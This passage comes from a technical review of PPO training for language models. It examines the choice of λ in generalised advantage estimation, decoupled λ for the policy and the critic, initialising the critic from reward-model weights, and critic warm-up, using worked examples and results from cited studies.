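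Âₜ = (1 − λ) · [ Âₜ⁽¹⁾ + λ Âₜ⁽²⁾ + … + λᴰ⁻² Âₜ⁽ᴰ⁻¹⁾ ] + λᴰ⁻¹ Âₜ⁽ᴰ⁾.

With λ = 0.95, the weights for the first token are 0.05, 0.0475, 0.045 and 0.857, and the weighted average is 0.415. The full return gets most of the weight only because the response is so short.

Programs use a simpler form. The error that occurs l tokens later is part of every estimate longer than l steps, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. Therefore

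Âₜ = δₜ + λ δₜ₊₁ + λ² δₜ₊₂ + … = δₜ + λ Âₜ₊₁.

The program starts at the last token, whose advantage equals its own error, and works backwards. For the third token it computes 0.38 + 0.95 × 0.195 = 0.565.

| Token | Critic's prediction | Return | Advantage at λ = 0 | at λ = 0.95 | at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.415 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.98 | −0.195 | 0.342 | 0.38 |
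| 3 | 0.4 | 0.975 | 0.38 | 0.565 | 0.575 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.995 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.195 |

The choice of λ determines whether PPO makes the second token more or less likely. At λ = 0 PPO makes it less likely, because the critic's prediction fell from 0.6 to 0.4 when the policy chose it. At λ = 1 PPO makes it more likely, because the response ended up better than the critic had predicted. The first update would be a mistake if the critic was wrong to lower its prediction, and the second would be a mistake if the token was a bad choice that later tokens made up for.

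Schulman and colleagues compute the advantages before training the critic on the batch. If the critic trained first and fitted the batch perfectly, every prediction error would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from it.

### Bias and variance

An estimate has high variance if it scatters widely around its average, and it is biased if the average itself is wrong. Larger batches reduce the effect of variance but not of bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful because it can lead training to a poor policy no matter how much data is used.

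At λ = 1, the advantage is the return minus V(sₜ). V(sₜ) serves only as a baseline, so even a very inaccurate critic adds no bias, but the estimate has high variance because the return depends on every token sampled afterwards. At λ = 0, the estimate does not depend on anything after the next state, so it varies much less, but any error in the critic's prediction for that state biases the update. Zheng and colleagues describe GAE as a middle ground between these extremes.

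Lowering λ can greatly reduce variance. Suppose all prediction errors in a 1,000-token response have the same variance and are uncorrelated. The variance of the first token's advantage is then 1,000 times that of a single error at λ = 1, but about 10 times at λ = 0.95.

The discount factor γ also reduces variance, but it does so by changing what counts as a good response. According to Schulman and colleagues, γ below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, whereas λ below 1 does so only if the critic is inaccurate. With γ = 0.99, a score of 1 at the end of a 50-token response would be worth 0.61 at the first token, and the same score after 100 tokens only 0.37. The policy would therefore learn to prefer short responses. If the scores were negative, it would learn to prolong them. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) gives the preference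 for short responses as the reason for setting γ to 1, which leaves λ as the only control over bias and variance.

The usual λ of 0.95 comes from tasks unlike text generation. Schulman and colleagues got their best results with λ between 0.92 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for walking on two legs. Setting λ to 0 caused too much bias. Their walking robots received a reward at every time step, mainly for moving forward, so many of an action's effects showed up in the rewards soon afterwards. A language model, by contrast, gets nearly all of its reward at the last token.

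### How the final score fades

In a token's advantage, the temporal-difference error l tokens ahead has weight λˡ. Only the last error includes the reward model's score. With λ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 14 tokens.

| Tokens between the current and the last | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

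In *VAPO*, Yue, Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) make this fading central to their case against the default. They call the weight of 0.006 effectively zero and conclude that a fixed λ of 0.95 leaves the advantages in long responses highly vulnerable to the critic's errors.

The conclusion holds only because critics are inaccurate. The term that fades is the last prediction error, the part of the score that the critic did not predict. An exact critic would already have included everything predictable about the score in its earlier predictions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) derive this for text in *TPPO*. Each token leads to exactly one next state, so with exact values the one-step error equals the true advantage. All later errors then average zero, and fading them out removes only noise.

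Suppose that the first token of a 1,001-token solution determines whether it uses a good method, which succeeds 90% of the time, or a bad one, which succeeds 10% of the time. The policy chooses each half the time, and success earns a reward of 1. An exact critic predicts 0.5 before the choice and 0.9 or 0.1 after it, so the first token gets an advantage of +0.4 or −0.4 even at λ = 0, with the reward 1,000 tokens away. If the critic instead predicts 0.5 at every token, every temporal-difference error before the last is zero. At λ = 0.95, the last error contributes to the first token's advantage with a weight of 5 × 10⁻²³, so the policy learns almost nothing about which method to choose. At λ = 1 it would still learn, but from a noisier signal.

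Trained critics can be poor at predicting how the value changes within a response. Wang and colleagues tested PPO's critic on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, using Qwen3-8B-Base. At nine points in each response, they sampled up to 128 continuations and used the share of correct answers to estimate the true value. The critic correctly predicted whether the value rose or fell from one point to the next 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, no better than chance. In one response, the policy followed a correct step with a false claim that an equation had a single solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose slightly.

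Their critic learned from rewards of 0 or 1 and may do worse than one trained on a reward model's graded scores. Still, a critic's average prediction error can look acceptable even when the changes between its predictions, which GAE uses when λ is below 1, carry almost no information.

### Separate values of λ for policy and critic

λ also affects what the critic learns. The usual target for its prediction in a state is the advantage plus the old prediction, Âₜ + V(sₜ). In the four-token example, λ = 1 gives the observed returns as targets: 0.97, 0.98, 0.975 and 0.995. With λ = 0.95 the targets are 0.915, 0.942, 0.965 and 0.995, and with λ = 0 they are 0.59, 0.405, 0.78 and 0.995. The lower λ is, the more the critic learns from its own later predictions. In a long response, the early targets then contain almost nothing of the actual score until the critic has learned to predict it at later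 positions.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, use λ = 1 for the critic and a lower value for the policy, which they call decoupled GAE. They argue that the critic can tolerate noisy targets because it fits them by ordinary regression, whereas noise in the advantages slows the policy's learning. Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), combines decoupled GAE with pretraining of the critic.

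Schulman and colleagues had already separated the critic's λ from the policy's, training the critic on full returns while using a lower λ for the policy. They also tried computing the critic's targets with the lower λ and noticed no difference in performance. If the critic's λ matters more for language models, a likely reason is the long wait for a single reward.

Yuan and colleagues tested VC-PPO on Qwen2.5 32B, after fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples of the desired reasoning format. The training problems were past problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and some artificially constructed hard ones. The verifiable reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. They used no KL penalty because they thought a policy could not exploit such a rule the way it can exploit a learned reward model. When comparing λ values, they limited the context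 to about 8,000 tokens and kept the critic's λ at 1.

| Test | Policy λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, single attempt (%) | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME, any of 32 attempts (%) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA science questions (%) | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
| Codeforces programming | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

The 12-point gap between λ = 0.99 and λ = 1.0 on single attempts is substantial, but the difference between 0.95 and 0.99 is too small to rank them. The researchers recommend any value from 0.95 to just below 1. These results also limit the argument that a lower λ hurts learning because the final error fades before it reaches early tokens. Over several thousand tokens, λ = 0.95 passes almost none of the final error back to the first token, yet the policy learned better than at λ = 1. The critic, pretrained on full returns, must have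 provided enough information about the answer to make up for its bias.

A second table in the paper compares VC-PPO with and without decoupled GAE, which uses separate λ values for the policy and critic. VC-PPO scores 41.9 on single AIME attempts with it and 29.4 without it. The scores without it are the same as those for λ = 1.0 above on single AIME attempts, 32 attempts and GPQA. Only the programming score differs, at 9.9 instead of 8.4. The row for the full method nearly matches λ = 0.99, although the paper gives 0.95 as the setting for comparisons with ordinary PPO. So "without decoupled GAE" most likely means λ = 1 for both policy and critic. If so, the comparison shows that the policy benefits from a λ slightly below 1, but not what happens when the critic's λ drops below 1 too, which is the problem decoupled GAE was meant to fix.

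*VAPO* offers better evidence on that point. Its full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, again with Qwen2.5 32B and verifiable rewards, but only 33 without decoupled GAE. *VAPO* attributes the drop to the reward decaying as it propagates back to earlier tokens, which makes sense only if λ was below 1 for the critic as well in that run.

### Does an arbitrary critic add bias?

Yuan and colleagues also claim to prove that any critic, however inaccurate, can be used to compute the policy's advantages without adding bias. They write the advantage as a weighted average of multi-step returns minus V(sₜ), then correctly remove V(sₜ) because it is a baseline. But when λ is below 1, the multi-step returns still contain the critic's predictions for later states. Those states depend on the token chosen, so errors in the predictions do not cancel.

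A small example shows how much this can matter. A policy chooses between two first tokens, A and B, with equal probability. Every response that starts with A earns 1, and every response that starts with B earns 0. The critic is right about A but predicts 2 for every state after B. If n tokens follow the first, the critic's later predictions have a total weight of 1 − λⁿ in the first token's advantage, and the observed return has the weight λⁿ. The average gradient for the log-odds of A is then

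0.25 · [ 1 − 2 (1 − λⁿ) ].

At λ = 1 the expected gradient estimate is 0.25, which equals the true gradient, and training makes the better token, A, more likely. At λ = 0.95 with one further token, the estimate is 0.225, which is slightly too small. With 100 further tokens it is −0.247, and training makes the worse token more likely. Using more samples would make an update in this wrong direction more likely.

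The result agrees with the 2015 analysis, in which λ below 1 introduces bias to the extent that the critic is inaccurate. GAE does allow the critic and the policy to use different values of λ, so a narrower version of the claim holds. Training the critic with λ = 1 is useful because its targets are then the observed returns, which should make its predictions more accurate, but errors in those predictions still matter.

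### λ = 1 in other reasoning experiments

Other researchers have had more success with λ = 1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared PPO with GRPO on the MATH problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active at a time. PPO was considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close to it at λ = 1. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two other projects that trained with λ = 1 and γ = 1. With these settings, PPO was notably stable in Open-Reasoner-Zero and clearly outperformed GRPO in Logic-RL.

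These findings need not contradict VC-PPO's table. If a program uses the same λ for the  critic and the policy, as many do, raising it from 0.95 to 1 improves the critic's targets and also removes the critic's bias from the advantages. VC-PPO had already set the critic's λ to 1 and pretrained the critic, so there was less bias left to remove, and setting the policy's λ to 1 mainly added noise.

One report, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes the opposite problem. In a PPO run with λ = 1 on four olympiad problems, the returns grew exponentially from around step 100, while runs with λ below 1 on eight problems from MATH were stable. λ may not be the cause, because the problems were few and differed between the two settings.

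Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, point out that most such studies compare λ = 1 with values so low that the final reward disappears over the length of a response. For responses of up to 8,192 tokens, they tried λ = 0.999888, which a search over 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1 would miss. At this value, the first token of a response of maximum length keeps about 40% of the final error, compared with a fraction of about 10⁻¹⁸² at λ = 0.95. On a mixture of reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model earned clearly higher training rewards with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1, averaged over two seeds.

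### Matching λ to the length of the response

If the right λ depends on length, a fixed value cannot suit a batch that mixes short and long responses. *VAPO* sets the policy's λ separately for each response of l tokens:

λ = 1 − 1 / (α l).

The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which is α l under this rule. GAE therefore looks ahead over a constant fraction of the response instead of a constant number of tokens. *VAPO* uses α = 0.05, which gives a λ of 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Removing the rule lowered the AIME score from 60 to 45.

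The rule does not solve the problem that motivated it, though. The weight of the final error at the first token is about e^(−1/α) for any long response, as *To Critic Or Not To Critic* also derives. For α = 0.05 this is 2 × 10⁻⁹, far less than the 0.006 that the paper had dismissed as effectively zero. For responses shorter than 400 tokens, the rule gives a λ below 0.95, such as 0.8 at 100 tokens. The improvement must therefore have another source. In a 10,000-token response, the rule extends the range over which GAE adds up errors from about 20 tokens to about 500. A plausible explanation is that the critic's random errors cancel out over this longer range, while real changes in its predictions remain. The final reward also directly affects more of the tokens near the end.

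Later work uses larger values of α. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) compares three settings of the policy's λ, with the critic's λ at 1 and a reward at the end of the response. A fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training set fastest, but the validation score declined markedly. Setting λ to 1 avoided the decline but slowed learning. The length-dependent rule with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise. At this α, the first token keeps about 8% of the final error. Venkatraman and colleagues chose a value equivalent to an α of about 1.1.

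| Setting | Weight of the final error at the first token |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.95, 100 tokens after the first | 0.006 |
| Length-dependent, α = 0.05 | 0.000000002 |
| Length-dependent, α = 0.4 | 0.08 |
| λ = 0.999888, 8,192 tokens | 0.4 |
| λ = 1, any length | 1 |

Using the critic's predictions less often can also reduce the bias. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) divides the response into segments and uses the critic only at their boundaries, so λ applies once per segment instead of once per token. Under simplifying assumptions, an upper bound on the bias shrinks as the segments get longer. In training runs with Qwen3-8B-Base, the method produced higher average scores on four test sets than both λ = 1 and a length-dependent λ.

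### λ with a learned reward model

Most of these experiments used verifiable rewards and responses of thousands of tokens. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) ran the main test with a learned reward model in *Back to Basics*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each reduction in λ.

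Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to the initial policy. A robot's policy usually starts from random parameters, while a language model after supervised fine-tuning gives most of its probability to a few sensible tokens at each step. The language model's updates therefore vary less, and accepting bias to reduce the variance further gains little. Ahmadian and colleagues also argue that the critic itself is unnecessary for this kind of training.

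Their evidence on λ is weaker than the steady decline suggests. It consists of training rewards, the same reward-model scores that the policy is trained to maximise. A setting that raises these scores faster could also lead to over-optimisation sooner, which the researchers say they did not study. They also did not test any values between 0.95 and 1, the range that contained the best values in the later reasoning experiments.

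The effect of λ also depends on response length. In the same study, responses to the dialogue prompts averaged only about 17 tokens after PPO training. At that length, λ = 0.95 still leaves the first token with 44% of the final error, so the fading is mild. The Reddit summaries of Huang and colleagues, with 53 sampled tokens, are an intermediate case. PPO worked well there with λ = 0.95, which leaves the first token with 7% of the final error. For 53 tokens, the length-dependent rule with α = 0.4 would give λ = 0.953, almost exactly the traditional value. Nobody chose 0.95 for this reason, but the match may help explain why the default caused little trouble with summaries and so much with long reasoning. For responses of several hundred tokens, common in today's assistants, the same rule would give values above 0.99.

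Training with a learned reward model usually includes a KL penalty, and a low λ can upset the balance between the penalty and the reward model's score. The score arrives only at the end of the response, so for early tokens a low λ shrinks it much more than the penalties on nearby tokens. Suppose a 100-token response has a score of 1 and an average penalty of 0.005 per token, and, as an extreme case, the critic always predicts zero. At λ = 1, the first token's advantage contains the full score of 1 and penalties of 0.5. At λ = 0.95, it contains 0.006 of the score and penalties of 0.1, so the penalties outweigh the score by about 16 to 1. The policy would then mostly learn to stay close to the reference model early in the response. A better critic reduces the imbalance because its predictions already include the expected score. VC-PPO and similar reasoning experiments could not have shown this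 effect because they did not use a KL penalty.

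## Starting the critic from the reward model

PPO uses the critic's predictions from the first iteration, before the critic has learned anything about the policy, so the critic's starting weights matter. When the reward model is learned, researchers usually copy these weights from it. The practice goes back to Stiennon and colleagues, who did not test other starting weights.

### Two tasks that coincide only at the end

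The reward model's training adjusts one output per response, the score at the last token. The critic has to predict, before every token, the average return over all the ways in which the current policy might continue:

V(sₜ) = E[ rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T | sₜ ].

Suppose an unfinished summary still lacks the main point of the post. Finished summaries score 2 if they include the point and −1 if they don't. The critic should predict 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7 if the policy goes on to add the point 90% of the time, but −0.4 if the policy adds it only 20% of the time. The reward model gives the unfinished text the same score whichever policy is writing. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls this dependence on the policy the fundamental distinction between the two functions.

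Once a response is complete, the critic has no possible continuations to average over, so its task is the same as the reward model's. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes advantage of this by using a trained critic as a reward model. The critic was trained during 800 steps of PPO on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. On responses from an early policy, it gave a randomly chosen correct response a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one 94% of the time.

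Copying in the other direction is harder. The critic's prediction before a token is its output at the previous token, and the value after the last token is zero by definition. GAE therefore never uses the output at the end-of-text token, which is the only output that the reward model's training constrained.

### The case for copying the weights

Yuan and colleagues trace the practice to an "apparent similarity", since both networks read the same input and produce a single number about a response. A language model's output at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so one pass over a finished response yields a prediction for every position. A reward model can therefore serve as a critic without changes to its architecture. Its inner layers have also learned to extract information from early tokens, because the final score depends on them. But its output layer has not been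 trained to turn that information into predictions at those positions.

The shared scale of the outputs is a better reason to copy the reward model, as long as the reward is the reward model's own score. If typical responses score about 2, the critic should learn to predict values near 2, minus the expected KL penalties. This reason does not apply to a verifiable reward, because a reward model's scores can range from −5 to 5 while a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. As *Best Practice Critic Optimization* points out, an average of rewards must lie between the lowest and highest possible reward, so a prediction of −5 would be wrong for any policy. That paper passes the critic's output through an arctangent function to keep it within the range.

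The remaining argument for starting the critic from the reward model is that the reward model has already been trained on human preferences. Huang and colleagues write that starting there can greatly improve the first policy updates and reduce the policy's drift over training, but they cite earlier work for the claim and did not test it in their reproduction.

However, being good at judging mathematics may not be enough to predict how well a particular, weaker model will do. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate how likely an 8-billion-parameter model was to solve a mathematics problem, given its partial solution. They measured the true probabilities by sampling many continuations and checking the answers. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, or a typical error of about 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Including the weaker model's size and average success rate in the prompt reduced the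 mean squared error to 0.129. An ordinary critic trained on the weaker model's own results reached 0.067 on problems of the same kind.

Preferences may carry over better in open-ended tasks. In *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the return in such tasks depends largely on the text and little on which policy wrote it. They train a value network once on preference data and use it as a frozen critic. On three benchmarks for assistants, their policies matched or surpassed those trained with established methods, including PPO. Unlike a copied reward model, their network learns to predict the return at every token, and it takes other responses from the policy as input to help infer how that policy behaves. They prove that training a reward model and then a critic is equivalent to training a value network directly, but the proof assumes that both resulting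 networks are already close to the true values. The results support learning a critic from preference data, but not using a reward model's raw outputs as the critic's predictions.

### What a copied critic predicts

Huang and colleagues print the outputs of a 1-billion-parameter reward model after each of the first six and last five tokens of a summary. Only the final output, 0.65, is a valid score, and the example shows how far off the earlier ones can be.

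A critic with the same weights would initially predict these numbers. At λ = 1 and without KL penalties, each token's advantage is the final score minus the prediction before that token. The table shows the advantages calculated from the printed values. Its last column shows the ten advantages after whitening, which subtracts their mean of 5.04 and divides by their standard deviation of 2.07. In training, the advantages would be whitened over a whole batch.

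| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | −4.87 | 5.52 | 0.23 |
| 3rd | −4.47 | 5.12 | 0.04 |
| 4th | −5.85 | 6.50 | 0.70 |
| 5th | −4.99 | 5.64 | 0.29 |
| 6th | −7.04 | 7.69 | 1.28 |
| 7th | −6.57 | 7.22 | 1.05 |
| 4th from last | −4.63 | 5.28 | 0.11 |
| 3rd from last | −3.93 | 4.58 | −0.22 |
| 2nd from last | −1.83 | 2.48 | −1.24 |
| End of text | 0.24 | 0.41 | −2.24 |

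If the policy's summaries of this post usually score about 0.65, a correct critic would predict about 0.65 at every token, and all ten advantages would be near zero. The copied critic instead gives the second token an advantage of 5.52 and the last one 0.41, a difference due only to their positions.

Whitening removes the large average from the advantages but not their slope. Instead of making every sampled token more likely, as it would without whitening, PPO makes most early tokens more likely and the last few less likely, although nothing suggests that the last few were bad choices. Whitening also always scales the advantages to a standard deviation of one, so the slope becomes as large as a real difference in quality would be.

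Yuan and colleagues attribute the low early values to a reward model's tendency to score a response lower the more of it is missing. The summary that Huang and colleagues print only partly fits this explanation. The reward model's outputs fall unevenly from −4.87 to −6.57 over the first six tokens and rise from −4.63 to 0.65 over the last five. This reward model may therefore distinguish finished from unfinished text more than it tracks gradual progress, but Huang and colleagues do not print the outputs in between, and one summary is too little evidence to be sure.

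### Collapsing length in long reasoning

Yuan and colleagues identified copying the critic's initial weights from the reward model as one cause of PPO's failure on long mathematical reasoning. Their baseline used such a critic, a λ of 0.95, verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Soon after training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy on the AIME competition problems fell. The baseline ended with 5.6% of single attempts correct, compared with 41.9% for their full method, VC-PPO. With 32 attempts per problem, the baseline solved 36.7% of the problems and VC-PPO solved 76.6%.

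The reward could hardly have caused the shortening directly, since the automatic check covered only the final answer. The researchers therefore examined the advantages and found that they correlated strongly with token position and were most positive for the earliest tokens. When they trained the critic on responses from the initial policy before starting PPO, response length no longer collapsed.

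This is good evidence that the critic caused the problem, but the AIME scores do not show how much of it came from the critic's starting weights. The run that added only advance training of the critic scored 29.4%, but it probably also raised λ from 0.95 to 1, so the score may reflect both changes. The paper also does not identify the reward model used to initialise the critic, although the task did not need a reward model.

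### Why low early predictions can shorten responses

According to Yuan and colleagues, the positive advantages make the model favour early tokens, which leads to shorter responses. They do not derive this step, and it does not follow from the slope alone. A policy cannot choose more early positions. When an early token has a positive advantage, PPO raises its probability relative to other tokens that could appear in the same position. Response length depends on whether the policy ends or continues the response at a given point.

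At λ = 1, an error in the critic's prediction changes the advantages of ending and of continuing by the same amount, so it cancels on average, as any baseline does, however steep the slope. Even if the whitened advantages in the table were preferences for certain tokens, they would favour longer responses, because the end-of-text token has the lowest advantage.

The cancellation can still be very noisy. Suppose that late in a response the policy has a 0.001 probability of ending at each step, and that every choice there has an advantage of −1. Each time the policy continues, the update raises the log-odds of ending by 0.001. When it ends, the update lowers them by 0.999. The average update is zero, but about 999 of every 1,000 samples make ending more likely, and a small batch may not contain any that make it less likely.

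With λ below 1, the errors no longer cancel. Suppose that the copied critic predicts −5 for any unfinished text. The policy can stop now and score 0, or write one more token, followed by n others, and score 1. Continuing is the better choice. The advantages are

stop: 0 − (−5) = 5,
continue: λⁿ · (1 − (−5)) = 6 λⁿ.

At λ = 1, continuing has an advantage of 6 and stopping has an advantage of 5, so their order is correct. At λ = 0.95, the advantage of continuing falls to 4.9 when four tokens follow and to 0.04 when a hundred do. The advantage of stopping remains 5 because the final score is received immediately and counted at full weight. PPO therefore learns to stop early, even though this lowers the score.

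This calculation suggests a more convincing explanation of how the copied weights lead to short responses. The critic undervalues unfinished text, and a λ below 1 makes the advantage of continuing depend on those low predictions. The same error also causes the slope in the advantages. A reasoning model would rarely stop mid-sentence, but it can stop checking its work and give an answer. If the critic predicts −5 before that answer, even a wrong answer with a reward of −1 looks like a gain of 4.

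The effect also depends on how the critic's predictions rise through the response. If they rise by 5 points in equal steps over 5,000 tokens, each step adds 0.001. At λ = 0.95, GAE adds up about 20 steps, so the advantage stays at only about 0.02 until the last few dozen tokens. The long slope that Yuan and colleagues observed therefore requires predictions that rise faster near the beginning than later, or some other source of error.

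A reward model can also make responses longer. Zheng and colleagues started their critic from the reward model too, but responses grew longer in their collapsed runs. In the test pairs they inspected, where their Chinese reward model's scores differed most from human judgements, the response it scored higher was notably longer each time. Training on such a reward encourages longer responses, and this may outweigh any bias from the critic's starting weights. Copied weights may therefore cause shortening, but they do not determine response length by themselves.

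### How quickly the critic recovers

The initial error would do little harm if the critic corrected it within a few updates, but at a low λ the critic's early training targets consist almost entirely of its own predictions. For the earlier critic that predicts −5 throughout a response ending with a reward of 1, the target for a position followed by n tokens is −5 + 6λⁿ.

| Tokens that follow | Target at λ = 0.95 | Target at λ = 1 |
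|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | −2.85 | 1 |
| 100 | −4.96 | 1 |
| 1,000 | −5.00 | 1 |

At λ = 0.95, the correction spreads back from the end of the response over many iterations. It may spread faster than the targets imply, because updating a neural network's prediction at one position also changes its predictions at others. Still, from the start of training, a 50-token summary gives the critic a useful target at almost every position, whereas a reasoning response of several thousand tokens does so only near its end. In long responses, the traditional λ therefore prolongs the error introduced by the copied weights.

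### Comparisons with other starting weights

Three research groups compared starting the critic from the reward model with starting it from a language model that has a new output layer. Zheng and colleagues used a learned reward model and PPO-max, their stabilised version of PPO for dialogue. Starting the critic from the SFT model instead of the reward model affected numerical stability early in training, but the runs converged to similar results, and they concluded that PPO can train the critic from either model. They consider the reward model an imperfect starting point because the critic must give feedback at every step, but PPO-max still uses it and trains the critic further before the policy starts to learn.

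The comparison is based on training curves, so it is good evidence that starting the critic from the SFT model does not make PPO fail, but it could have missed a modest difference in the final responses.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of open language models, describes a clearer difference between starting the critic from the reward model and starting it from the SFT model. The team trained on about 200,000 prompts over some 400 iterations, also with a learned reward model. The critic that started from the reward model had a higher loss during the first iterations, but after about 20 its loss was consistently lower and the policy earned higher rewards. The report suggests that the early loss reflects a basic difference between reward modelling and the critic's task, and that the later gain comes from a better grasp of how to assess responses. The team did not test these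 hypotheses separately.

The InternLM2 team built the critic from the reward model's inner layers but dropped its output layer, so the critic did not inherit numbers like those in the summary example. In the standard setup, the team trained the critic for 50 iterations before updating the policy. If the comparison included this phase, the 20 poor iterations ended before they could affect the policy. The only evidence about the final policy is its reward, and a critic that resembles the reward model may help the policy raise that model's score without making the responses better for people.

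*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training Llama 3.1 models after pretraining, made the comparison with verifiable rewards. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a correct answer received a reward of 10, a wrong answer 0, and a response without an end-of-text token −10. One critic started from a general reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses to varied prompts. The other started from the same model as the policy. That model had been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons between responses without a separate reward model.

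The team ran both critic initialisations with six values of β from 0.001 to 0.1. Starting from the reward model produced the highest GSM8K test score and higher averages over all the team's benchmarks. Both initialisations could improve on the initial DPO model, but with either one, the average fell considerably when the policy moved far from its starting point, so a better critic did not prevent over-optimisation.

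The advantage on GSM8K was probably small in absolute terms, because the entire reinforcement learning stage raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3% to 87.6%. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of training on preference data, because the DPO model was trained on such data too. The reward model had additionally been trained to rate a response with a single number.

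| Study | Reward | Alternative to the reward-model start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Learned | SFT model, new output layer | Similar results, early differences in stability |
| *InternLM2 Technical Report* | Learned | SFT model | Reward-model start worse for about 20 iterations, then lower loss and higher reward |
| *Tulu 3* | Automatic check | DPO model | Reward-model start better on GSM8K and on average |
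| Yuan and colleagues | Automatic check | Critic trained first on the initial policy's returns | Reward-model start alone led to collapse |

Unlike the others, Yuan and colleagues' experiment compares an unprepared critic with a prepared one. It does not show that an unprepared critic initialised from the SFT model would have done better.

### Output level and inner layers

A critic with a new output layer also starts with wrong predictions, and their size depends on the spread of the layer's random initial weights. For a network with hidden states of width d, Huang and colleagues use a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1) for the reward model's new layer. If the hidden values are about 1 in size, the outputs scatter by about 1 around zero. *S3AC* (2026) uses 1/(d + 1) for its critic, which was trained on verifiable rewards. At a width of 2,048, this reduces the scatter to about 0.02, so the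 critic initially predicts nearly zero everywhere.

A randomly initialised critic can fail even though it doesn't inherit a reward model's slope. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports that such a critic made the policy collapse immediately when a language model learned multi-turn tasks. Setting the output layer's weights to zero and its constant term to 0.1 could be enough to prevent this. The critic then predicts 0.1 for every text, so its predictions don't reflect quality, but they start at a reasonable level and have no slope. The researchers still recommend training the critic first, in case the chosen constant is wrong.

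These results distinguish the effects of copying a reward model's inner layers from those of copying its output layer. The inner layers may contain useful knowledge about responses, which would explain the later gains in InternLM2 and Tulu 3. The output layer wasn't trained to score unfinished responses, so its values before the end of a response can push the policy in the wrong direction until the critic has corrected them. InternLM2 keeps the inner layers but discards the output layer.

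Recent work on reasoning often uses an automatic check instead of a reward model, so there is no reward model to start the critic from. *VASPO* (2026) starts each critic from the policy's weights with a new output layer and trains it on the initial policy's results. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) likewise starts the critic in its PPO baseline from the policy, and uses λ = 1. A separate reward model would have to be trained on other data, as in Tulu 3, and might contain little information about the task.

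### When a reward-model start works

Response length is a more likely explanation for the conflicting results than the type of reward alone. Tulu 3 and VC-PPO's baseline both started the critic from the reward model and used verifiable rewards with λ = 0.95, but only the baseline collapsed. Tulu 3 limited its GSM8K responses to 1,024 tokens, and school mathematics problems usually need far fewer, whereas VC-PPO's AIME experiments allowed about 8,000. In shorter responses, the final reward reaches a much larger share of the critic's targets, and answering quickly reduces accuracy less.

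The studies also differed in whether they penalised the policy for moving away from the reference model. Tulu 3 and the two studies with learned reward models did, which limits the damage while the critic is still wrong. VC-PPO's baseline did not. Its policy had also learned its long reasoning format from only a few dozen examples, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that a critic poorly matched to the policy can easily disrupt such a pattern.

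With a learned reward model and short responses, the reward model's weights are therefore a reasonable starting point for the critic, and the SFT model's weights are a workable alternative. The evidence is weakest for long responses scored by a learned reward model. The critic could benefit most in that case from starting with information about what the reward model scores highly, but it would also take longest to correct the outputs it inherited.

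## Training the critic before the policy

Training the critic before PPO starts, called critic warm-up, can keep its bad initial predictions from affecting the policy. The program freezes the initial policy, samples responses from it, and trains only the critic until it predicts the returns of those responses.

### The procedure

Yuan and colleagues call the warm-up in VC-PPO value pretraining and describe it in three steps.

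1. The fixed SFT policy keeps writing new responses, and the critic learns to predict their returns. With λ = 1, every target is an observed return that contains none of the critic's own predictions.
2. This continues until the critic's loss and its explained variance, a measure defined below, show that it has converged.
3. The program saves the critic, and every later PPO run from the same policy can load it.

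The policy is frozen while the critic trains, so the correct predictions don't change and the critic's task is ordinary regression. The frozen policy is usually an exact copy of the reference model, which makes all log-ratios zero, so the critic learns to predict the score alone. KL penalties become part of what it predicts only once PPO begins.

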